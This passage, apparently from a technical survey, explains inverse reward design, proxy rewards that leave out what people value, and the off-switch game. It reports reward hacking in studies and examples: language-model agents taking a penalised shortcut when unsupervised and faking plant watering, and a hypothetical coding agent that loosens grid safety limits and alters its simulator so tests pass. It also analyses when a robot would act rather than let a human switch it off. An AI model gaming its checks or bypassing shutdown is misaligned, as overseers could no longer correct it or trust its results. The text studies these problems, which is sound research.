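Lava is different, because the training world has none. Suppose the robot begins with a 10 percent probability that each lava square costs Alice an extra 20, and a 90 percent probability that it costs nothing extra. In both cases the dirt route is worth 4 and the grass route 2, so in both cases she penalises grass with probability 0.88. The posterior probability that lava is harmful is:

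(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.88) = 0.1

Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava, but the robot learns nothing from that about whether lava is safe. Its belief about lava stays the same as its prior.

### Approximating the normalising constant

Z(*w*) has only two terms in the example, but in a realistic problem it has one for every reward the designer might have written, possibly infinitely many. Calculating each term requires working out how the robot would behave under that reward.

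The robot can't leave Z(*w*) out. Suppose one candidate objective adds 100 to the value of every route. Then exp(β V) becomes enormous for every proxy, and the candidate looks far more likely than the others, although it explains Alice's choice no better. Dividing by Z(*w*) cancels the extra 100.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of rewards, plus a term for the case where the designer wrote the candidate *w* itself. Hadfield-Menell's thesis suggests that the extra term helps because a sum of exponentials is often close to its largest term, and no reward produces behaviour that scores better on *w* than *w* itself.

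The other approximation sums over all the routes the robot could take in the training world, instead of over rewards. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, treats this behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the objective from those demonstrations. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more skilled.

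According to the thesis, a written reward is useful even if it ends up standing in for demonstrations, because people often can't give real ones. Nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm by controlling its motors directly, but a person can say what matters and let a planner find the movement.

### Planning for the worst case

Now suppose Alice's robot is in a world with lava. The straight route takes four steps, one on lava and three on dirt, and a detour takes eight, all on dirt. A robot that takes the written reward literally values the straight route at 6 and the detour at 2, so it crosses the lava. If lava is harmful, the straight route's true value is −14.

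Uncertainty about the objective doesn't prevent this by itself. A robot that maximises expected reward values the straight route at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−14) = 4, which is still more than the detour is worth. It would take the detour only if the probability of harm were above 20 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. The robot draws a sample of objectives from the posterior and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. If the sample includes the objective under which lava is harmful, the worst scores are −14 for the straight route and 2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

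In worst-case planning, the robot's choice can depend on where zero is set on each candidate objective. Suppose option A is 2 better than option B on one candidate objective and 1 worse on the other. If B scores 0 on both, A's worst score is −1, so the robot picks B. If A scores 0 on both, B's worst score is −2, so the robot picks A. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. In preliminary tests, the best one was the average behaviour that the proxy produced in training. Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped, because no single sampled objective then had to contain the worst case for every type of terrain.

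### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and about 5 percent of each test map was lava. There were four conditions:

- **Side effects.** The robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but never meets lava in training.
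- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree about the terrain in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the proxy relies on the sensor that mistakes it for the target.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classifier features.** The designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attaches rewards to the labels.

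The experiments measured how often robots touched lava, comparing those using inverse reward design with a baseline robot that followed the proxy literally. The paper shows these rates in a bar chart, without exact figures. Robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the baseline in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, and the results for raw observations were similar. In the reward-hacking condition, the robots using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

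All the methods did much worse with classifier features. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target. The inference also used only the labels, which omitted much of the information that made lava look unusual. This is worrying because real systems often apply rewards to the output of a trained classifier.

### Asking the designer more questions

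A single reward reveals little about options the designer never had to compare. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Its designer wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she rewards only low prices, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she thinks the job is done. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

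In their method, the designer chooses between rewards. In the example, she chooses between two that both ignore layovers, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. With five possible rewards, there are only five possible answers to which is best, but 120 possible rankings. The method selects questions whose answers it can't predict, but avoids those the designer would answer more or less at random.

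Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and on a grid world with hot and cold objects. Plain inverse reward design learned more from its first answer, but questions offering small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to lower regret in new worlds after as few as five questions. Choosing questions that were expected to be informative helped further. Asking the designer to set the weight of one feature at a time was also enough.

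The designers in these tests were simulated, and their mistakes followed the same formula, with the same β, that the inference assumed. Real people's mistakes may not follow it. The method also can't solve the original lava problem, because questions about a world without lava can't reveal how bad lava is. Overnight flights were different because they were among the options in training, even though the assistant never wrongly picked one.

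### One reward for each environment

Designers usually try to find one reward that works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each reward as independent evidence about one underlying objective and multiplies the likelihoods.

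Suppose Alice writes a second reward, this time for the world with lava, and chooses one that sends the robot on the detour over one that sends it straight across. She would almost certainly make this choice if lava were harmful, but would make it only 1.8 percent of the time if lava were harmless. The robot's probability that lava is harmful therefore rises from 10 to 86 percent.

Ratner and colleagues ran one study with 30 people on grid worlds and another with 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set the rewards with sliders. On average, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time than writing a single reward for all of them and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier. Treating the single reward as evidence too, as inverse reward design does, reduced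 its regret, but separate rewards still did better, so some of their benefit came from dividing up the work.

In follow-up studies, the benefit was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With two or all five, the methods performed about equally. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what the robot should do.

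### When the assumptions fail

The robot has to know which world the designer had in mind. Suppose Alice's robot wrongly believes that she tested her first reward on the map with lava. On that map the reward leads the robot straight across the lava, which a designer who minded lava would almost never accept. The robot's probability that lava is harmful therefore falls from 10 percent to about 1 in 80 million. It crosses the lava, as a robot that took the reward literally would, and sees no reason to ask first.

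The formula also treats the designer's mistakes as random and independent. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but has a habit of penalising it, and does so in five worlds like the first. Each penalty multiplies the odds that she minds grass by e², about 7.4, so the five together take a robot from even odds to about 22,000 to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors. The model also leaves out deception, since it assumes that the designer is trying to produce good behaviour in training.

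The true objective must also be among the candidates, or at least close to one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use weighted sums of features, and they point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would describe what the designer wants. Mindermann and colleagues found that this kind of mistake can be hard to notice. When the true objective was nonlinear but the robot had only linear candidates, its uncertainty about the objective became low, yet it still performed badly in new worlds.

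Even when all of this holds, a cautious robot gives up some reward. Suppose an unfamiliar square on the straight route is 90 percent likely to contain gold worth an extra 20 and 10 percent likely to be lava. The route is now worth 22 on average, but its worst case is still −14, so the robot takes the detour worth 2. A household robot that meets new objects every day would lose a lot of reward this way. Methods that optimise for the worst objective correlated with the proxy make a similar trade. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to use their uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. This seems right to me, because one answer about the square would be worth far more than the detour saves.

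### Whose objective the method recovers

Inverse reward design can at best recover the designer's payoff. If the designer is also the user, this gives the robot and the user a common payoff, as in CIRL. If the designer and the user are different people who want different things, inferring the designer's payoff more accurately can leave the user worse off.

Suppose a travel site rewards its booking assistant for buying the cheapest flight. One airline pays the site a commission, and in the site's tests that airline was always the cheapest, so the reward led to the bookings the site wanted. A customer can now choose between a $200 flight and an otherwise identical $230 flight from the partner airline, which would pay the site $40. An assistant that follows the written reward buys the $200 flight. If the assistant has instead asked the site about other cases and correctly inferred that it wants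 commissions, it buys the $230 flight, and the customer pays $30 more.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis treats who should define a system's goals as a separate ethical question. The formula can't settle it, because it contains only one person's objective. A model of the travel site would need the customer as another player.

### Prompts as evidence of intent

Little work since 2025 seems to have applied the full method to language models, although some researchers have used similar ideas. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, compare a prompt to a proxy reward and the user's intent to the true objective. For example, a coding agent told to maximise test coverage can write tests that run every line but check nothing. In their experiments, a small neural network examined runs afterwards and detected 83 percent of hacks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the other runs.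 They leave open how to recover what the prompt left out.

Inverse reward design suggests interpreting the prompt in light of the situation the user was imagining, which was probably a programmer writing tests to find bugs. For that programmer, "maximise coverage" and "test the logic" lead to much the same work, so the prompt is no evidence that the user would accept empty tests. This approach is harder to apply to prompts than to robots, because a robot's designer can hand over the training maps, but nobody records what a user was imagining. Language models may be able to guess, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing, but a wrong guess could make them as overconfident as the robot with the wrong map.

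*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also treats the intention behind a prompt as a hidden quantity. It trains a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, to favour those that match this intention and to give less weight to their other features. It computes the intention from the prompt alone, whereas inverse reward design also uses the situation in which someone wrote the instruction. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models, cites the 2017 paper too.

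One advantage of a prompt over a reward function is that the user often writes it, so inferring the intent behind it would then recover what the user wants. But the developer chose the rewards that trained the model, and those rewards influence how much weight the model gives to the user's intent.

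## Proxy objectives that leave out things the human values

A robot that uses inverse reward design is cautious about things its reward leaves out, but most AI systems simply pursue the reward they have. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied rewards that cover only some of the things a person values. They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps optimising such a reward will eventually leave the person worse off than before it started, and that there is no limit to how large the loss can be.

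### A world with limited resources

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and the human, who is the system's designer, would like more of each. The designer's true objective is a utility function U(*s*), which gives the value of state *s* and rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute uses up resources that could have gone to another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

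The human can change the world only through the robot, and can give the robot only a proxy utility that depends on some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum, or forever if the proxy has no maximum. The assumption that only the proxy influences the robot is more pessimistic than Wang and Huang's version of the several-tasks model, in which the system also responds partly to what the principal really values.

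Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. The designer's utility is the unweighted sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, because users' attention and screen space are limited. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

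Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts from a chronological feed with high diversity and well-being. If it raises revenue and engagement quality together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
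| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises to 20 and then falls. When the proxy reaches 14, which is 99 percent of its maximum, the designer is no better off than at the start. To gain the last 0.14 points on the proxy, the system gives up the last 2 points of diversity and well-being. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy wouldn't help, since the system would raise those two to 7.07 each and reduce the others to zero.

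### When the loss has no limit

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there (Theorem 1). To see why, suppose diversity were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The resulting loss can be small. In the recommendation example, the minimum is zero, and the designer gets 14.1 instead of 16. An unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall much further. For example, suppose a platform's utility is watch time plus well-being, and a watch time of *w* reduces well-being from 100 to 100 − *w*². If well-being can't fall below zero, a robot that maximises watch time stops at *w* = 10, and utility drops from 100 to 10. If well-being can fall to −300, the robot stops at 20 and utility is −280. If it can fall to −9,900, the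 robot stops at 100 and utility is −9,800.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which every incomplete proxy leads to losses like these. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy contains and however it weights them. This is true exactly when, for every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as that level is compact. This means that moving the world far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or brings utility below that level.

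Compactness guarantees that, among the states at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot could still raise the proxy score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising one in the proxy. Any state with a higher proxy score must lie below the chosen level, so the robot will go below it.

The condition fails if the robot can exchange one attribute for another at a constant rate forever. If each added unit of watch time always reduced well-being by one unit, utility could stay at 100 no matter how much watch time the robot added.

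Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect the condition to diminishing returns through a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level *x* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*x*). Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. Once both attributes are at 5, both sensitivities are 0.1, and any further shift lowers utility. Theorem 2 applies whenever every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, as long as U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resources needed for an extra unit never get close to zero.

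### Preventing the loss

The simplest remedy is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any increase in the proxy is then an increase in utility, provided the proxy matches the human's values for the attributes it includes. In the recommendation example, this is safe but brings no improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, their squares use up 98 of the 100, so the system can do no better than its starting scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality. The remedy is also hard to build, because the robot has to avoid affecting many things nobody has told it about.

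The human could instead update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off, but this isn't enough if the robot may be wasteful. A robot that destroyed a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue would still be improving its proxy, so the best plan against the worst possible robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps it raise the attributes in the proxy.

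Under Theorem 3, small changes by an efficient robot raise utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the human does. At the start of the example, these attributes are revenue and engagement quality, so the designer's proxy is the right one for a while. The designer should switch the system off when all four attributes reach 5. But if the system gets from the first row of the table to the last between two check-ins, the designer is too late and utility still falls to 14.1.

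Updating the proxy can also stall too early. Suppose three attributes are at 3 and the fourth is at 8.54, for a utility of 17.5, and the proxy can include only two attributes. The three low attributes have the same sensitivity, so no two attributes rank above the rest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Combining the two remedies solves this. In each round, the human puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In the stalled case, the robot first evens out a 3 and the 8.54, making both 6.4. It then evens out another 3 and a 6.4, making both 5, and does the same with the remaining pair. Utility rises from 17.5 to 18.8, then 19.4, then 20, the maximum possible. This method always converges to the best state if U is concave and C is convex (Proposition 5), which roughly means that as an attribute increases, utility never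 starts to rise faster and cost never starts to rise more slowly.

These remedies require knowledge that the designer may not have. To rank the sensitivities, the designer needs at least a rough idea of the community's well-being, which was left out because it is hard to measure. A rough idea is probably enough at the start, when the sensitivities differ by a factor of seven, but not near the best state, where they are almost equal. The robot must also let the designer change the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it will.

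### How realistic are the assumptions?

Real systems optimise only up to a limit, because training runs end and a recommender has a finite catalogue. In the table, a system that stopped before its proxy score reached 14 would have left its designer better off than at the start. The theorems describe what happens eventually but not how soon, so they can't show that any particular system has passed its peak.

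The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the robot can use. This is plausible for a feed, where each extra advertisement replaces something else. But a dishwashing robot gains nothing from the loss of a painting on the wall, unless it can sell the painting to buy detergent. Some omitted attributes rise with the proxy, as when better recommendations please users and bring in more revenue. The assumption is more realistic for more capable robots, because they can find uses for more things.

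### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, without assuming anything about resources. They call a proxy unhackable if, for any two policies, the one that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward.

Suppose a human values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic more than cleaning both other rooms. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth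 2.5 together, more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60 percent of the time, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank them exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof is easiest if the robot can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst. Any other policy has the same score as one such mixture on the true reward and as one on the proxy. If these mixtures were different,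 a mixture between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the proxy would be hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. But if the robot has a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

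This result covers far more situations than the theorems about omitted attributes, but it shows only that a harmful change exists, not that an optimiser will make it. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if it gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

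### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this into their definition of a hackable proxy. The proxy must have a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as typical human driving. It is hackable if optimising it fully yields less true reward than the base policy does.

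In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. When people drive normally, a higher average speed comes with shorter commutes. But a policy that maximises average speed parks cars across the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The recommendation example shows the difference. If the feed had started with three attributes at 1 and well-being at 9.85, utility would have been 12.85, and full optimisation would have raised it to 14.14. The proxy would still rank some states wrongly, but the designer would gain from optimising it.

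Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. With all gains in standard deviations under the base policy, it is:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy departs from the situations and actions common under the base policy. A policy that spends all its time in half of those situations, and so visits each twice as often, has a χ² of 1. One that spends all its time in a fifth of them has a χ² of 4. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have done harm.

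One approach is to train the AI on the proxy minus a penalty, based on χ² divergence, for reaching different situations than a base policy would. Developers of language models already penalise departures from a base model, but they compare the probabilities of individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the base policy by that comparison, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty would be large in this case because the patient reaches very different glucose levels.

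The results below are median true rewards from five training runs, and higher is better. The third column uses the best version of the χ² penalty for each task.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
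| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented hacking on every task. It also achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 16 percent in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of some decisions about restrictions. A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour can stop a system from increasing that cost, but it gives the system no reason to reduce it.

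### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They find an exact formula for that worst case. Measured in standard deviations, the true gain is at least:

*r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

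When *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, this bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8, while the earlier bound guaranteed 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the two bounds are almost the same.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the four tasks in the table and on a small grid world, with five training runs each. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's policies and remained competitive on the true reward. They found that the earlier method's policies still sometimes visited situations that the base policy never reaches, because the network that estimates the departure from the base policy was undertrained. Training that network more made the earlier method more robust too.

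One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the worst case used only those features. Liu and colleagues also tested it on features of the true reward that were missing in training, such as political cost. Its performance declined, while that of the version without the assumption hardly changed. Assuming that the list of features is complete therefore brings back some of the original problem.

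Both methods need a value for *r*, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments chose the setting with the highest true reward, which isn't possible in practice. They instead chose *r* by worst-case performance, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They know of no principled way to choose the best value.

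### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain for a very capable system to optimise it safely. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the best that a policy can do with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result when a highly capable system optimises an arbitrary reward. They expect this to be far worse, because the system would rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to anything people want. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen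 threshold between the two.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who thought of this could forbid it, but there are too many other possible failures to list.

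Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the true reward. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these averages. A small *p* raises the requirement because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to identify many safe ones as alternatives.

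The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If the threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and the figure for arbitrary optimisation is 0.001, then *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer must provide about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is a large but not impossible amount of feedback. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, with a single outcome for the coding agent possibly taking terabytes to specify and the designer possibly needing millions or billions of outcomes.

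The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version for groups of similar outcomes with equal value. They argue that the requirement stays enormous if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. That condition is doubtful for broad groups. For example, "the grid ran normally all year" covers a vast number of detailed histories, and a capable system could nearly always bring about one of them.

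Their other main result, which is more encouraging, is that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will together do better than the harmless baseline, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In the recommendation example, utility is also highest partway through optimisation. But the theorem doesn't specify where to stop, and limiting optimisation also limits what the system can achieve. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the reward as the system works.

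### Language-model agents in small grid worlds

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how language model training loses information about what people value. A reward model condenses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested how agents behave when their reward leaves something out. They converted small grid worlds into text. Some have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal.

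In one world, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In another world, agents should water tomatoes but can also make all the plants look watered without watering them. There, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one.

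A boat-race world rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants the agent to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4 on the hidden reward, close to the maximum.

Since the prompts withheld the goal, low hidden scores could partly reflect bad guesses about the task. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in the boat race with Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, so the missing instruction explains much but not all of the failure. High hidden scores can also be misleading. In a world designed to test whether agents accept interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

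They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward in the supervisor world but only about 25 on the hidden one. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 22 and 0. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and more detailed feedback on individual steps didn't fix the problem in the supervisor world. Because of the cost, they stopped the largest model's runs in these two worlds before training had fully settled.

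In the boat race, the models did badly on the hidden reward without coming close to maximising the proxy, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems the harm comes from optimising the proxy too far. Completing laps would also have earned more observed reward, up to about 50 by Çağatan and Zhao's estimate, but the models found a quick way to score, repeated it and never discovered anything better. They needed more exploration, so limiting optimisation wouldn't have helped.

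## When a robot with a different payoff still accepts being switched off

When a proxy reward leaves something out, the designer may need to stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that depend on stopping it, and they assume that it will cooperate. But almost any goal gives a robot a reason to stay on. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that could stop a person from switching it off, and work out when it would prefer to leave the choice to that person.

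### The off-switch game

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act** without giving the human a chance to intervene, which is worth U.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

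As in CIRL, the robot's payoff is the human's payoff, which is U if the robot acts and 0 if it is switched off. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring to the human therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so it can't be worse for the robot than acting without deferring or switching itself off.

Deferring beats acting by the harm the human prevents, which is the probability that U is negative times the average loss in that case. It beats switching off by the probability that U is positive times the average gain in that case. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both amounts are above zero, so deferring is strictly best.

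Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is unsure whether Alice would like an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 is the 0.4 probability that she refuses times the average loss of 20 that she then avoids.

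If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant is 90 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel, so it gains only 0.5 by asking. If it knew the exact value, it would gain nothing by asking, so it would be indifferent between asking and doing what it knew to be best.

The robot gains from deferring because the human's decision depends on U, and so gives information about U that the robot doesn't have. If the switch went off at random, deferring would give a mixture of the average value of U and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two.

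### A robot with a bias

The argument also works for some robots whose payoff differs from the human's. Suppose the action's value to the human is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and its value to the robot is the human's value plus a fixed bias *b*. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to both the human and the robot. A robot with a positive bias values the action more than the human does, and one with a negative bias values it less.

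The human allows the action half the time. The actions they allow are worth 1/2 on average to them and 1/2 + *b* to the robot. The robot's three options are therefore worth:

- acting: *b*
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 1/2 × (1/2 + *b*) = 1/4 + *b*/2

Deferring beats acting when the robot's bias *b* is below 1/2, and it beats switching off when *b* is above −1/2. The robot therefore defers when *b* is between −1/2 and 1/2, and is indifferent at the two ends. The table gives four cases.

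| Bias | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Robot's choice | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.05 | Switch off | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Defer | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 | Defer | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | Act | 0 |

While the robot defers, the human loses nothing from its bias, because the human decides by their own payoff. Once the bias is large enough that the robot stops deferring, the human loses the whole 0.25. A robot that is too keen to act takes harmful actions along with good ones, and on average these cancel out. If it is too reluctant, it causes no harm but never does anything useful. The change is abrupt, and robots with biases of 0 and 0.49 behave identically in this game, so a designer who watched them defer couldn't tell which was close to the limit.

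How biased a robot can be and still defer depends on how uncertain it is about the human's payoff. If that payoff ranges from −*w* to *w*, the robot defers when its bias is between −*w*/2 and *w*/2. A robot with a bias of 0.3 would defer at first, but if other evidence showed that the human's payoff was between −0.2 and 0.2, it would act without asking. Enough learning can give a robot with any fixed bias a definite reason not to defer, whereas learning can at worst leave a robot that shares the human's payoff indifferent.

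A human who can make a binding promise can partly remedy this. Suppose the bias is 0.6 and the human promises to allow any action worth at least −0.2 to them. Deferring is then worth 0.6 to the robot, the same as acting, so it has no reason to bypass the human. The human's average payoff is 0.24, only 0.01 less than with an unbiased robot. The promise has to be binding because, once the robot has deferred, the human would rather refuse actions worth between −0.2 and 0.

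### Payoffs that are only correlated

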